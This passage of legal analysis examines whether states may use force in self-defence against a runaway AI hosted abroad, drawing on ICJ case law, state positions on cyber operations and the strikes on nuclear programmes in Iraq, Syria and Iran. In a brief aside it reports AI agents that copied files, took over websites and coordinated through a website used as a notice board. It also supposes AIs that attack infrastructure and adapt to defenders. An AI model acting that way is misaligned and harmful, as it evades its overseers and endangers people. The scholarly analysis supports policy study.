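Self-defence is the only exception to the ban on force that a state can invoke without anyone's permission, so a government blocked by a veto in the Security Council would probably turn to it next. Article 51 makes the right depend on an armed attack. An ally may fight on the victim's behalf, but in the Nicaragua case the International Court of Justice required the victim to declare itself attacked and to ask for help. The right does not apply in the fourth variant of the case, where the AI harms only people in the host state, because no other state has suffered an attack.

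### How much harm amounts to an armed attack

The Court said in 1986 that an armed attack differs from lesser uses of force in its "scale and effects". It was considering armed bands that one state sends into another. A raid by such a band is an armed attack if it would have been more than a "mere frontier incident" had regular troops carried it out. Giving weapons to rebels is not an armed attack. A state can therefore suffer unlawful force and still have no right to respond with force. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force, but no other state has publicly taken that position on cyber operations. The African Union's 55 members endorsed the Court's distinction in 2024.

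Governments apply the same test to cyber operations by comparing the damage with what conventional weapons would do. New Zealand gives the example of an operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling and causes serious damage and loss of life. Norway would include one that severely damages critical infrastructure, and perhaps one that crashes an aircraft. If an AI caused such a disaster abroad, the scale of the harm would not be in dispute. The law does not require a response in kind, so the victim state could respond with missiles.

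Deaths in hospitals raise a problem of causation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) discusses a ransomware attack that locks a health care provider out of its systems, causing serious harm or death to patients. The United States asks whether the operation "proximately" resulted in the deaths. If an AI altered the doses on infusion pumps and patients died as a result, their deaths would easily meet that standard. If it wiped a hospital's appointment records and patients died months later on a waiting list, the link would be much weaker.

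Some governments also accept that disabling a system can be an armed attack even without physical damage. Singapore says a sustained, long-term outage of its critical infrastructure could be an armed attack, while France excludes effects that are limited or reversible. Under these positions, a national power failure lasting a month in winter could qualify, but a blackout lasting one evening would not.

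States have not settled whether purely economic damage can amount to an armed attack. Only France has clearly said that it can, if the damage is considerable. Finland says the question needs further consideration, and the Netherlands notes that there is no consensus on cyberattacks that cause neither deaths nor physical damage. When states adopted the Charter in 1945, they did not understand economic measures to be force. If an AI ruined a country's banks, the government could cite France's position, but it would be relying on a minority view to justify killing people.

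France, Singapore and NATO also accept that a series of smaller cyberattacks can together amount to an armed attack if they come from the same source or from sources acting in concert. Copies of one AI model might count as a single source, though they share little except their code when they work on unrelated tasks. Evidence that they coordinated would be more persuasive, and one example is the German website that OpenAI's agents used as a notice board. Even taken together, the known intrusions of 2026 fall far short of an armed attack, because the agents copied files and took over websites but killed nobody.

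### Whether an accident can be an armed attack

The Oil Platforms judgment of 2003 is the main authority for requiring intent. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq war, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker under the American flag. The following April, a mine damaged an American frigate, the Samuel B. Roberts. The United States blamed Iran both times and attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. The International Court of Justice rejected the American plea of self-defence, mainly because the evidence did not establish that Iran was responsible. It also remarked that the missile, fired from more than 100 kilometres away, could not have been aimed at that particular ship. It said the United States had not shown that another mine was laid with the "specific intention" of harming American vessels.

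Those remarks are better read as being about proof. Both sides in that war had laid mines in a busy shipping lane, and the United States had to show that somebody had attacked it, rather than that its ships had run into a danger meant for others. The Court also left open whether the mining of a single warship could justify self-defence. Read literally, the remarks would rule out self-defence against most runaway AI, because malware that spreads to every computer it can reach is not aimed at any particular country. A strict requirement of aim would also deny self-defence to the victims of the most indiscriminate weapons, and the judgment gives no reason for that result.

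Buchan examines the related question of whether a state breaches Article 2(4) if it uses force by mistake. Most commentators say it does not, because a breach requires hostile intent towards the victim. They cite the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which the United States blamed on an outdated map. China protested but did not expressly accuse the United States of breaching the ban on force. Buchan replies that China called the bombing an attack and held NATO responsible whether or not it was deliberate, and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the Charter. He adds that after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran argued that a mistaken identification would not make the act any less unlawful. In his view, a state is responsible for the forcible effects it causes, whatever it intended.

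Recent statements on cyber operations mostly support him. Australia and New Zealand consider effects that were "intended or reasonably expected", and International Law Blog observes that such formulas rarely require proof that anyone specifically intended the harm. But the United States lists the actor's intent among the factors that help identify an armed attack.

If accidental damage can be unlawful force, then sufficiently grave accidental damage can presumably be an armed attack. States still could not go to war over every accident, because force in self-defence must also be necessary. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was over once the bombs had fallen, so Chinese force in reply would have been punishment. But if a runaway AI keeps attacking a power grid, the victim still has something to defend against.

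But Buchan's argument covers only AI that states deploy. It would help a state harmed by a runaway military system, because the system's acts are attributable to the state that launched it. If a private company's model caused the harm, the victim state must first show that self-defence is available against non-state attackers.

### Attackers that are not states

The Court has twice cast doubt on self-defence against private groups. In 2004 it gave an advisory opinion on the barrier Israel was building in the occupied West Bank, which Israel defended as protection against Palestinian attacks. The Court said that Article 51 recognises self-defence against an armed attack "by one State against another State", and that Israel had not attributed the attacks to any foreign state. It added that the threat came from territory Israel controlled. The opinion therefore may not settle whether a state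 can invoke self-defence against a group that attacks from abroad. Judge Rosalyn Higgins pointed out that Article 51 does not require the attacker to be a state.

A year later, in the Congo case, Uganda claimed it had acted in self-defence against rebels based in Congo. The Court found that the rebels' attacks were not attributable to Congo and rejected the claim. It expressly declined to decide whether states have a right to defend themselves against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Judges Bruno Simma and Pieter Kooijmans criticised the Court for avoiding the question, and thought this right should exist even where no state was behind the attack.

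State practice since 2001 has been more favourable to the right. The day after the attacks of 11 September, the Security Council condemned them in a resolution that reaffirmed the right of self-defence. NATO invoked its collective defence clause, and few governments objected when the United States attacked Afghanistan in October. But Afghanistan's Taliban government had sheltered al-Qaeda, so the case is a weaker precedent for attacking a state that has not sheltered the attackers. Governments were less tolerant in 2008, when Colombia bombed a guerrilla camp in Ecuador and the Organization of American States called the raid a violation of Ecuador's sovereignty.

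The same disagreement exists over cyberattacks. The *Tallinn Manual* reports that most of its experts would allow self-defence against non-state groups. Brazil would not, partly because cyber operations are so hard to attribute that other states could not check whether a claim of self-defence was abusive. France also requires a state to be behind the attack, directly or indirectly. It made an exception for Islamic State in Syria, which it called a "quasi-State", and it accepts that state practice may change the rule.

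### Whether an AI can be the attacker

If criminals steal an AI model and use it to attack a hospital, they are the attackers and the model is their weapon. An AI that acts against everyone's wishes has no human attacker behind it. Those who accept self-defence against "non-state actors" have had human groups in mind, so a government that invoked it against software alone would be asking to extend an already disputed right further.

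The best argument for the extension is that Article 51 protects the victim and does not specify who the attacker must be. A runaway AI might also behave much like an armed group: select targets, change its methods when defenders block it, and keep attacking for weeks. People in a neighbouring country who lost their water supply would need protection whether guerrillas or a program had cut it off.

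But "attack" has always meant something that people do. An armed group has members who can negotiate, surrender or stand trial, and the law can try to influence their decisions. If harm without any human decision can be an attack, it is hard to explain why a flood or an epidemic could not be one. In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive fallout across much of Europe. Other countries were angry that the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, but none claimed to be the victim of an armed attack. The precedent is imperfect because bombing the reactor would have made things worse, and because a fire does not choose targets or adapt to firefighters, as an AI might. That difference might persuade governments to treat AI differently, but none has yet said that it would.

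Even if an AI can be an attacker, a foreign air strike would hit the host state's territory and probably kill some of its people. The state claiming self-defence therefore also has to explain why a state that attacked nobody must accept the strike.

### The unwilling-or-unable test

The disputed unwilling-or-unable test permits a victim state to use force against a non-state attacker on another state's territory, without that state's consent, if the territorial state will not or cannot stop the attacks. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, treats Ashley Deeks's 2012 article as the leading account of the test's history. Deeks traced the test to the law of neutrality, under which a country at war could act against enemy forces on neutral territory if the neutral government failed to stop them from using it.

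Deeks also tried to make the test more precise by proposing steps for the victim state to follow. Before acting alone, it should seek the territorial state's consent or cooperation, ask it to deal with the threat, and give it adequate time to respond. The victim should then reasonably assess the territorial state's control over the area and the measures that state proposes, in light of its past behaviour. Deeks allowed exceptions, such as when a request would probably lead the government to warn the attackers. The United States did not notify Pakistan before the 2011 raid there that killed Osama bin Laden.

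Terranova finds earlier versions of the argument in South Africa's justification for raids into Zambia in 1980, Israel's for attacks in Lebanon in 1981 and Turkey's for operations in northern Iraq in 1996. Turkey's is the closest to a case of lost control, because Turkey said Iraq could not govern the area from which Kurdish fighters were attacking. So states have used the argument for decades, but a government's defence of its own raid is weak evidence that others accept the rule.

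The conflict in Syria produced much fuller evidence. Islamic State was attacking Iraq from Syrian territory, and on 20 September 2014 Iraq told the Security Council that it had asked the United States to lead strikes against the group. Three days later the United States sent its own letter, in which it claimed to be defending Iraq against Islamic State and itself against other militants in Syria. It said that the Syrian government "cannot and will not confront these safe havens effectively". Canada, Turkey and Australia used similar language in letters in 2015. Britain, Israel and the Netherlands have also endorsed the test.

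Germany and Belgium joined the campaign on a narrower ground, telling the Council that Islamic State had occupied part of Syria that was outside the Syrian government's effective control. That reasoning might cover an AI that had shut the host's police and engineers out of an entire region, but it would not cover one running in a data centre that the police could still enter, because the host would still control the land.

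Syria objected that it had not asked for this help and that the intervening states were distorting Article 51. Russia also insisted on Syria's consent, although in 2002 it had threatened to strike Chechen fighters in Georgia, arguing that Georgia was not stopping them. Venezuela, Cuba and Ecuador opposed the test. Mexico organised an informal meeting of Council members in 2021 to question how states were using Article 51 against non-state groups, and the Non-Aligned Movement, with about 120 members, opposes rewriting or reinterpreting the article. Most governments have never taken a position on the test itself. Because so many states openly oppose the test, it is hard to call it a general practice accepted as law.

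### A host that refuses and a host that fails

In the third variant, the host government denies the problem and refuses help while the AI causes blackouts and hospital failures abroad. If the harm is grave enough and an AI can be an attacker, this is the easiest case under the test. The refusal alone is not conclusive, because the government may sincerely believe the affected state is wrong. The affected state should show the government the network records, suggest that engineers from a third country examine them, and set a deadline based on how fast people are being harmed. If the host still does nothing, the affected state can reasonably call it unwilling.

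A host that is trying hard but failing is a harder case. It may have fully met its duty of due diligence, which would rule out even countermeasures, yet it could still be bombed because it counts as "unable" under the test. Supporters of the test reply that self-defence protects the victim and does not punish the host. That is a serious answer, but an innocent population would still suffer for another state's defence.

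Terranova, who writes about armed groups that use AI weapons, would remove "unable" from the "unwilling or unable" test. She expects the poorest countries to be the least capable of stopping such groups, so the present test would expose them to the most interventions. According to her summary of the existing criteria, lawyers judge a state's ability partly by whether it investigates attacks and prosecutes those responsible, but also by whether it has enough resources. A poor state could therefore meet every criterion about effort and still be judged unable because it lacks resources.

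The states most likely to host a runaway AI include the United States and China, whose engineers may be the best qualified to shut it down. If they cannot, a foreign government has to explain how it could. It might have a technique or a password that the host lacks, but it could share that with the host. A host that was trying to stop the system would normally accept the help, and any foreign action would then rest on its consent. If the host rejected a method that would work and do it little harm, it would begin to look unwilling rather than unable to stop the system.

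This leaves a smaller set of hard cases, in which the only remaining method would seriously damage the host. Suppose foreign experts want to destroy a data centre that also runs the host's emergency services. The host refuses and keeps trying to isolate the AI, while people die in the neighbouring country. Both governments are protecting their own populations. The unwilling-or-unable test lets the affected state decide, even though it would not suffer the damage from destroying the data centre, which is a good reason to distrust the test here.

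### Whether an offer of help must come first

Customary law requires self-defence to be necessary and proportionate, though Article 51 mentions neither condition. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) mainly covers governments that use AI to decide when to fight, but it begins with a detailed account of both conditions. Force is necessary only if the victim has no other reasonable way to protect itself. Alternatives may include negotiation, sanctions, police action and cyber defences. The victim need not try these first if it can reasonably expect them to fail.

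According to Roscini, the victim is also generally expected to demand that the attacker stop, unless the demand would plainly be useless. Demanding that a runaway AI stop would probably be useless. A request to the host state is much more useful, because the host controls the electricity and the buildings and has legal power over the company that made the system. In Oil Platforms, the Court counted against the United States its failure to complain to Iran about military activity on the platforms that US forces attacked.

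No treaty or judgment sets out a separate duty to offer help before using force, but the requirement of necessity implies one whenever help could work. If the affected state has engineers who could shut the AI down with the host's cooperation, it cannot truthfully say that force is the only way to protect itself until it has offered them. It may skip the offer only if there is no time to use the help or the host has already refused the same help. The offer should also be one that a government could accept. If the affected state demanded unlimited access to the host's military networks, the host's refusal would not show that force was necessary.

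Roscini records a view that lawyers should presume peaceful measures inadequate once an attack is under way. The presumption makes sense against an invading army, since a state should not have to negotiate while tanks advance. It is less convincing for AI, because even during the attack defenders may be able to block its traffic or repair the weakness it exploits. Force would also fail the requirement of necessity if surviving copies of the AI could continue the attack.

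The victim must also respond while the attack is still under way or there is a real prospect of another. Even if the Medicare breach had been grave enough, by the time Australia heard of it a military response would have been a reprisal, unless more attacks were likely. Whether a state may strike before any harm has occurred depends on separate, disputed rules about imminence.

In Oil Platforms, the International Court of Justice called the necessity requirement "strict and objective", with no room for discretion, so it will not simply defer to a government's own judgment that force was needed. This matters because false evidence is easy to produce. Roscini warns that disguised internet addresses and deepfakes could make an armed attack appear to come from the wrong state. If a runaway AI routed its traffic through a third country, the victim state could attack that country by mistake.

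### How much force, and against what

Proportionality limits the force to what is needed for defence. Some lawyers compare the damage on each side, and the Court leaned towards this approach in Oil Platforms when it weighed the American destruction of two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft against the mining of one ship that had not sunk or lost any crew. Roscini, like most scholars, prefers to compare the force with its defensive purpose. If cutting a cable would stop the AI, destroying the data centre would be disproportionate even if the AI had killed a thousand people. A larger operation might be proportionate if nothing less would stop the AI, even if it did more damage than the latest attack.

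The force should normally stay within the area from which the attack comes and end when the attack ends. Uganda failed on this point as well, because it took airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from the border that the rebels were attacking. Harm to civilians, the environment and third countries also counts. An affected state would have to consider harm to the hospitals and foreign companies that depend on a data centre, as well as to the people inside it.

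Roscini says that a state attacked by a private group must direct its force at the group and spare the host state's infrastructure, even military infrastructure, unless the group also uses it or the host state is responsible for the attack. This safeguard is much weaker for AI. An AI system needs computers and electricity, so it would use almost any infrastructure that an affected state might want to bomb. That state could describe a national grid as part of the attack. The exception for infrastructure the attacker uses should therefore cover only equipment whose loss would stop the harm, and only if no smaller target would be enough.

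### The case for and against a right of self-defence

The case for a right of self-defence against such harm starts with the consequences of denying it. Suppose an AI abroad is killing thousands of people by repeatedly disabling a country's water and power, its host state refuses all help, and a veto blocks the Security Council. If Article 51 does not apply, the victim state must let its people die rather than violate the territory of a state that could have saved them. The UN Charter's drafters called self-defence an inherent right so that a state's survival would not depend on other governments' votes.

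There is also an old precedent for using force on the territory of a state that has attacked nobody. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the Caroline, an American steamboat that private sympathisers were using to supply rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, left open the possibility that such a raid could be lawful, but required Britain to show a "clear and absolute necessity" for hostile acts in a country at peace. A supporter of a narrow right of self-defence against AI would say that it only applies this precedent to a new kind of attacker.

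The opposing case is that the self-defence claim depends on too many doubtful steps. The claimant must show that unintended harm can be an armed attack and that the attacker need not be a state, and both positions have considerable support. It must also show that the host state's failure to stop the harm opens its territory to force, which is openly contested, and that software can itself be the attacker, which no government has endorsed. The Caroline incident is not a precedent for treating software as an attacker, because people had organised the supplies and the rebellion, and the raid took place a century before the UN Charter banned the use of force.

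Opponents can add that the plea of necessity already covers dangers that nobody intended, and that it almost certainly does not excuse force. Classifying an accident as an attack would avoid that limit. It would also give every government capable of bombing another state a new justification for doing so, based on technical evidence that few others could check.

The opposing case better describes present law. A state that bombed a foreign data centre to stop a private company's runaway AI would probably lose in court, even if the harm was grave and the host had refused help. Its chances would be better if the AI was a weapon deployed by the host's armed forces, because the AI's attack would then come from a state and only intent would remain in dispute. The law could change if victim states made the broader claim openly and other governments accepted it.

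Article 51 requires a state that acts in self-defence to report to the Security Council immediately, and the state can make that claim in its report. The United States sent no such report about its operations against Nicaragua, and in 1986 the Court said that a missing report may indicate that the state did not believe it was acting in self-defence. The right to self-defence lasts only until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace. Roscini reads this to mean measures that actually protect the victim, so a resolution that only expressed concern about the AI would not oblige the victim state to stop defending itself.

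## Striking before the harm: imminence and the attacks on nuclear programmes

Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A government that wanted to bomb a data centre before the AI inside had harmed anyone abroad would have to show that the law lets it act sooner. No state has tried this with an AI. The nearest precedents are the attacks on nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, where states used force against a danger that had not yet materialised.

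### The Caroline formula and three different claims

Discussions of imminence usually start with Daniel Webster's 1841 letter about the British raid on the steamboat Caroline. Webster required Britain to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming", with "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and to show that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted this standard in 1842. He argued that the raid had met it, but regretted that Britain had not explained itself and apologised at once.

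Lawyers now cite the formula as a test for striking first, but Britain was interrupting a campaign that had already begun. The rebels whom the Caroline supplied had occupied an island on the Canadian side and fired at the shore.

A government that struck a runaway AI could make one of three claims. It could claim to be stopping an attack under way, for instance if the AI was shutting down the striking state's power stations. It could claim to be pre-empting an imminent attack, for instance if the AI had broken into the grid's controls and scheduled a power cut for midnight. Or it could claim to be preventing a distant attack, for instance if nobody had detected any plan but the AI was growing more capable each month.

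Nobody disputes that states may defend themselves against an attack under way, even if they disagree about whether software can be an attacker. Pre-emption, the use of force against an imminent attack, is less settled. The International Court of Justice expressly left the question open in the Nicaragua case. In 2004 a panel of senior figures appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted that a state may act against an imminent attack if nothing else would avert it. Prevention, the use of force against a more distant threat, has little support in law. The panel said a state with good evidence of such a threat should take it to the Security Council, and in the Congo case the Court held that Article 51 does not allow force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond its terms.

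### The last window of opportunity

Some lawyers think Webster's formula would make a state wait too long when it expects a nuclear attack. Schmitt proposed in 2003 that a state should be able to strike during the last window of opportunity to stop an attack that was almost certain to come. He applied this test to Iran in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), three days after Israel began bombing. The test has three conditions: the adversary has irrevocably committed to attacking, it is able to attack, and the victim will lose its chance of an effective defence by waiting. The attack may still be some way off. If any condition is missing, the strike is preventive, and therefore unlawful without the Security Council's authorisation.

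Schmitt found a "colorable" case on both sides. As evidence of intent, he cited 25 years of calls by Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, for Israel's destruction. Schmitt thought the side making the threats should bear the risk of being misread if there was doubt about whether Khamenei meant them. Nobody claimed that Iran had a nuclear weapon, but Schmitt considered it reasonable to take into account one that it would probably acquire soon, since Iran could then hide it underground. He had more difficulty with the claim that the window for acting was closing, because American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on 15 June, two days after the bombing began.

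In his reply on Opinio Juris, *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025), Kevin Jon Heller counts at most four states in favour of the test (Britain, the United States, Australia and probably Israel) and 120 against, because the Non-Aligned Movement holds that Article 51 is restrictive. The figure of 120 is a little high, since it comes from joint statements and one member, India, called its own air strike in Pakistan in February 2019 pre-emptive. But even if many of the 120 were wavering, support from four states would not make a general practice.

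Heller also objects that the test is too elastic, which is the more serious problem for AI. Schmitt required an existing capability to attack when he rejected Russia's excuse for invading Ukraine in 2022, but in 2025 he accepted a capability that Iran might acquire in the near term. Heller asks whether "near term" means a week or a year, and how likely the acquisition must be. He adds that a state with weaker bombs might be allowed to strike earlier, because its target would move out of reach sooner. But he concedes that waiting for an attack to begin may be too strict in an age of hypersonic missiles.

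### Letting a machine decide that the time has come

Grimal and Pollard's *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022) makes a more radical proposal, which would drop the imminence requirement for some decisions made by an AI. It describes an advanced robot that forecasts threats and may authorise force against them while they are still latent. The robot advises and makes decisions for the defending state, and the threats it predicts come from another state.

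A government that in 2021 fears an attack in 2029 cannot easily show that force is its last resort, because it has eight years to try something else. Grimal and Pollard answer that an AI could calculate every intervening move, as a chess engine does, and apply the necessity test to the situation it predicts for 2029. The AI could act in 2021 if that would cause less harm, provided it had also weighed the aftermath. Much of the early action they have in mind is propaganda, some of which would foreseeably lead other people to use force.

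Grimal and Pollard acknowledge that the law does not generally allow this. The chess comparison also assumes too much, because chess players can see the whole board and cannot change the rules, while governments conceal their plans and abandon them. Nobody could check the forecast before the strike or know afterwards whether the attack would have come. If a government used the method against a runaway AI, it would be bombing a foreign country because of one machine's prediction about another.

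### What the attackers knew

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. The evidence of danger was circumstantial. Iraq was hostile to Israel, and Israel saw no peaceful reason for an oil-rich country to want such a reactor. But Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found no breach at the site.

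Israel had stronger evidence about the building it destroyed at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria, on 6 September 2007. In April 2008 the American government released photographs from inside, which showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon. American intelligence officials were confident that it was a reactor but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, partly because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Other states could not examine the evidence before the bombing.

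The Stuxnet malware damaged the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran in 2009 and 2010. IAEA inspectors visited the plant regularly, and the Security Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. The sabotage slowed work that could have led to a bomb, but there was no sign that Iran was about to attack anyone.

The case against Iran was better documented by June 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, which lets inspectors check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Since 2019 Iran had failed to cooperate fully over undeclared material at several undeclared locations, and the IAEA could not verify that none of it had gone to weapons. Israel began bombing the next day. The finding showed that inspectors could not rule out a weapons programme, which falls far short of showing that Iran had decided to use a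 bomb. In March the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had said that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, though she noted that its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without one. The IAEA's rules required the board to refer its finding to the Security Council and the General Assembly, as Schmitt points out, but Israel attacked before there was time to do so.

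By February 2026 there was less evidence of an imminent threat. Shortly before the new war, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran was not then enriching uranium but was trying to regain the ability to do so. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* also cites members of Congress who had seen the intelligence and found no sign of an imminent threat. The director of the National Counterterrorism Center said the same when he resigned in March.

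### What they claimed in law

Israel defended the Osirak raid as self-defence, arguing that it had to bomb before the reactor started up because a later attack would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel was thus relying on a closing window of opportunity two decades before Schmitt proposed his test.

Israel made no legal claim about Al Kibar and did not officially admit the raid until 2018. Neither Israel nor the United States has admitted creating Stuxnet, so if they did create it, they asserted no right that other states could accept or reject.

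In June 2025 Israel told the Security Council that it had acted as a last resort in the "last window of opportunity" to stop Iran acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June and claimed to be defending Israel.

The second campaign, which the United States called Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026, and its opening strikes killed Khamenei. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) sorts the administration's shifting explanations into protecting Iranian protesters, changing the regime, and self-defence. Only self-defence could justify force without the Security Council's authorisation. The United States made its formal argument to the Council in its *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026). *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC* (McBrien, 2026) quotes the letter's description of the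 attacks as "necessary and proportionate actions" in self-defence and in defence of Israel.

The Americans stretched imminence in two ways. In the letter they argued that any assessment of the threat must take account of decades of Iranian misconduct, and they listed incidents going back to the embassy seizure of 1979. A history of attacks can help show that another is coming, but not when. Rubio's argument, which Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* examines, was that the United States faced an imminent threat because an Israeli attack on Iran was coming and the Iranians would retaliate against American bases. If that were enough, two allies could create an imminent threat whenever they liked, with one preparing an attack and the other citing the expected retaliation.

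In April, the State Department tried to avoid the problem by calling the campaign "only the latest round of an ongoing international armed conflict with Iran". Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) reproduces the statement. The late Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein had argued that once a war of self-defence begins, a state may fight on until the enemy is no longer a military threat. On that view, the United States did not need a new imminent threat in 2026. Schmitt had rejected this argument for the 2025 strikes, because a major shift in the fighting after a lull requires a new assessment of self-defence. The lull was longer in 2026, and a ceasefire had ended the previous round. The theory would be dangerous in AI cases too. A country that had suffered a serious AI attack in spring could claim to be in the same conflict in autumn and bomb without showing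 that another attack was near.

Some lawyers defend the 2026 campaign. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) disputes the consensus among academics and commentators that no plausible legal basis exists, and calls that consensus an echo chamber. But the consensus now includes Schmitt. According to Just Security, he and two colleagues wrote before the campaign began that no justification like the one he had considered in 2025 was available.

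### How other states reacted

The response to Osirak was the clearest. Twelve days after the raid, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 487, which strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. The Council said Iraq deserved redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to IAEA safeguards, but it imposed no sanctions. The United States voted for the resolution. Just Security quotes the American view that there was no evidence Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that a country's military capacity to injure another "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis" for defensive force.

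Israel's strike on Al Kibar drew hardly any response. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace but denied that it had been building a reactor, so it had little interest in a debate about what Israel had destroyed. The Council did nothing about the strike. It also did not take up Stuxnet, which Iran played down at the time.

Governments were divided over Israel's strikes in June 2025. Just Security records that the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Saudi Arabia strongly condemned them, while the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. That phrase is ambiguous, since a government can believe that Israel has this right and still doubt that the strikes were self-defence. The Security Council held emergency meetings but did not condemn the strikes.

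Western governments were also cautious in 2026. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* notes that Britain, France and Germany issued a joint statement calling on Iran to negotiate, without saying whether the attack was lawful. Australia's prime minister supported the strikes as a way to stop Iran getting a nuclear weapon. Yet Spain, and at first Britain, restricted military cooperation with the United States to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal. Those restrictions risked a quarrel with an ally, so they are better evidence of legal opinion than the joint statement.

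### What happened to the programmes

*Revisiting Osirak* (2011), a study by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer that draws on Iraqi sources, found that the Osirak raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, despite the raid's reputation for stopping Saddam Hussein from getting the bomb. The study also found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Iraq began enriching uranium at sites that inspectors did not know about, and a decade later it was close to being able to build a weapon. Inspectors discovered the scale of the work only after the Gulf War of 1991.

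Supporters of the raid reply, correctly, that Iraq still had no bomb when it fought that war. But the raid explains this only if Osirak would otherwise have produced a bomb by then. For that, Iraq would have had to divert plutonium from a reactor that French technicians and IAEA inspectors were watching.

The attack on Al Kibar was more successful. Syria cleared the rubble and is not known to have built another reactor. It had apparently depended on North Korean help and had little expertise of its own, whereas Iraq had many scientists and the money to keep them working.

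Stuxnet caused a shorter delay. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months, and its output of enriched uranium kept growing. A negotiated agreement in 2015 restricted the programme far more, until the United States withdrew from it in 2018. Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent that weapons normally need.

The 2025 strikes did much greater physical damage. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The 2026 campaign also hit nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). But the IAEA no longer knows what nuclear material Iran has. Its last figure for uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent is 440.9 kilograms, which its director general, Rafael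 Grossi, has said could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month but have been unable to since June 2025.

IAEA inspectors have also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to inspect it on the 13th, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), inspectors have visited only the nuclear power station at Bushehr since the June 2025 war, most recently in September. Iran refuses to discuss further inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites again.

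Diplomacy has not settled what will happen to Iran's enriched uranium. Before the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026, American officials told reporters that it would require Iran at least to dilute the uranium (Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026)). In November the head of Iran's national security council repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. On 7 December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes. Iran has lost most of its known capacity to enrich uranium, but it may still have the material for several bombs, and nobody outside the country can say where it is.

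### Whether the law has changed

Terry Gill, a Dutch-based professor of military law, concludes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that these episodes have not created a right to use force against the spread of nuclear weapons. Israel did not claim such a right when it bombed Osirak and Al Kibar, and silence or expressions of "understanding" from other governments do not show that they accepted one. He thinks almost the entire international community would have to agree to a new exception, because the ban on force is widely regarded as a peremptory norm.

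The later American and Israeli letters do not change this much. Both governments pleaded self-defence, so they were asking for a looser reading of an existing exception. Even the 2003 invasion of Iraq was officially based on Security Council resolutions, not on a right of prevention. The looser reading would change the meaning of imminence only if states broadly accepted it, and the governments that supported Israel in 2025 mostly avoided endorsing it.

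The political reaction to such attacks has changed more than the law. In 1981 the United States, Israel's closest ally, joined in condemning Israel's attack. In 2026 the United States was itself the attacker and held a veto in the Security Council, and several of its partners would not say that it had broken the law. A powerful state that bombed a foreign data centre as a precaution might therefore expect only mild criticism, but that would not make the attack lawful.

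### From a bomb programme to a runaway AI

People have already proposed strikes on AI facilities, and they often rely on a comparison with nuclear programmes. The comparison is misleading on one basic point, because an uncontrolled AI could cause a disaster that no government had chosen, whereas a government would still have had to decide to use any bomb that Iraq or Iran built.

The argument for acting early is stronger for a runaway AI than for a nuclear programme. A nuclear programme takes years to build, and even a finished bomb can go unused for decades. A runaway AI might already have everything it needs, and it could go from harmless activity to a serious attack without any of the political signals that foreign governments watch for.

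Deterrence is also less reliable against a runaway AI. When a hostile state is acquiring a terrible weapon, one reason to wait is that its leaders know what they would lose by using it. Nobody knows whether the threat of retaliation would restrain an AI, and the host government could not promise restraint on its behalf. A threat might push a reluctant host to cut the power, but it would achieve nothing if the host was already trying and failing to stop the system. Without deterrence as an alternative, the affected state could more easily argue that force was necessary.

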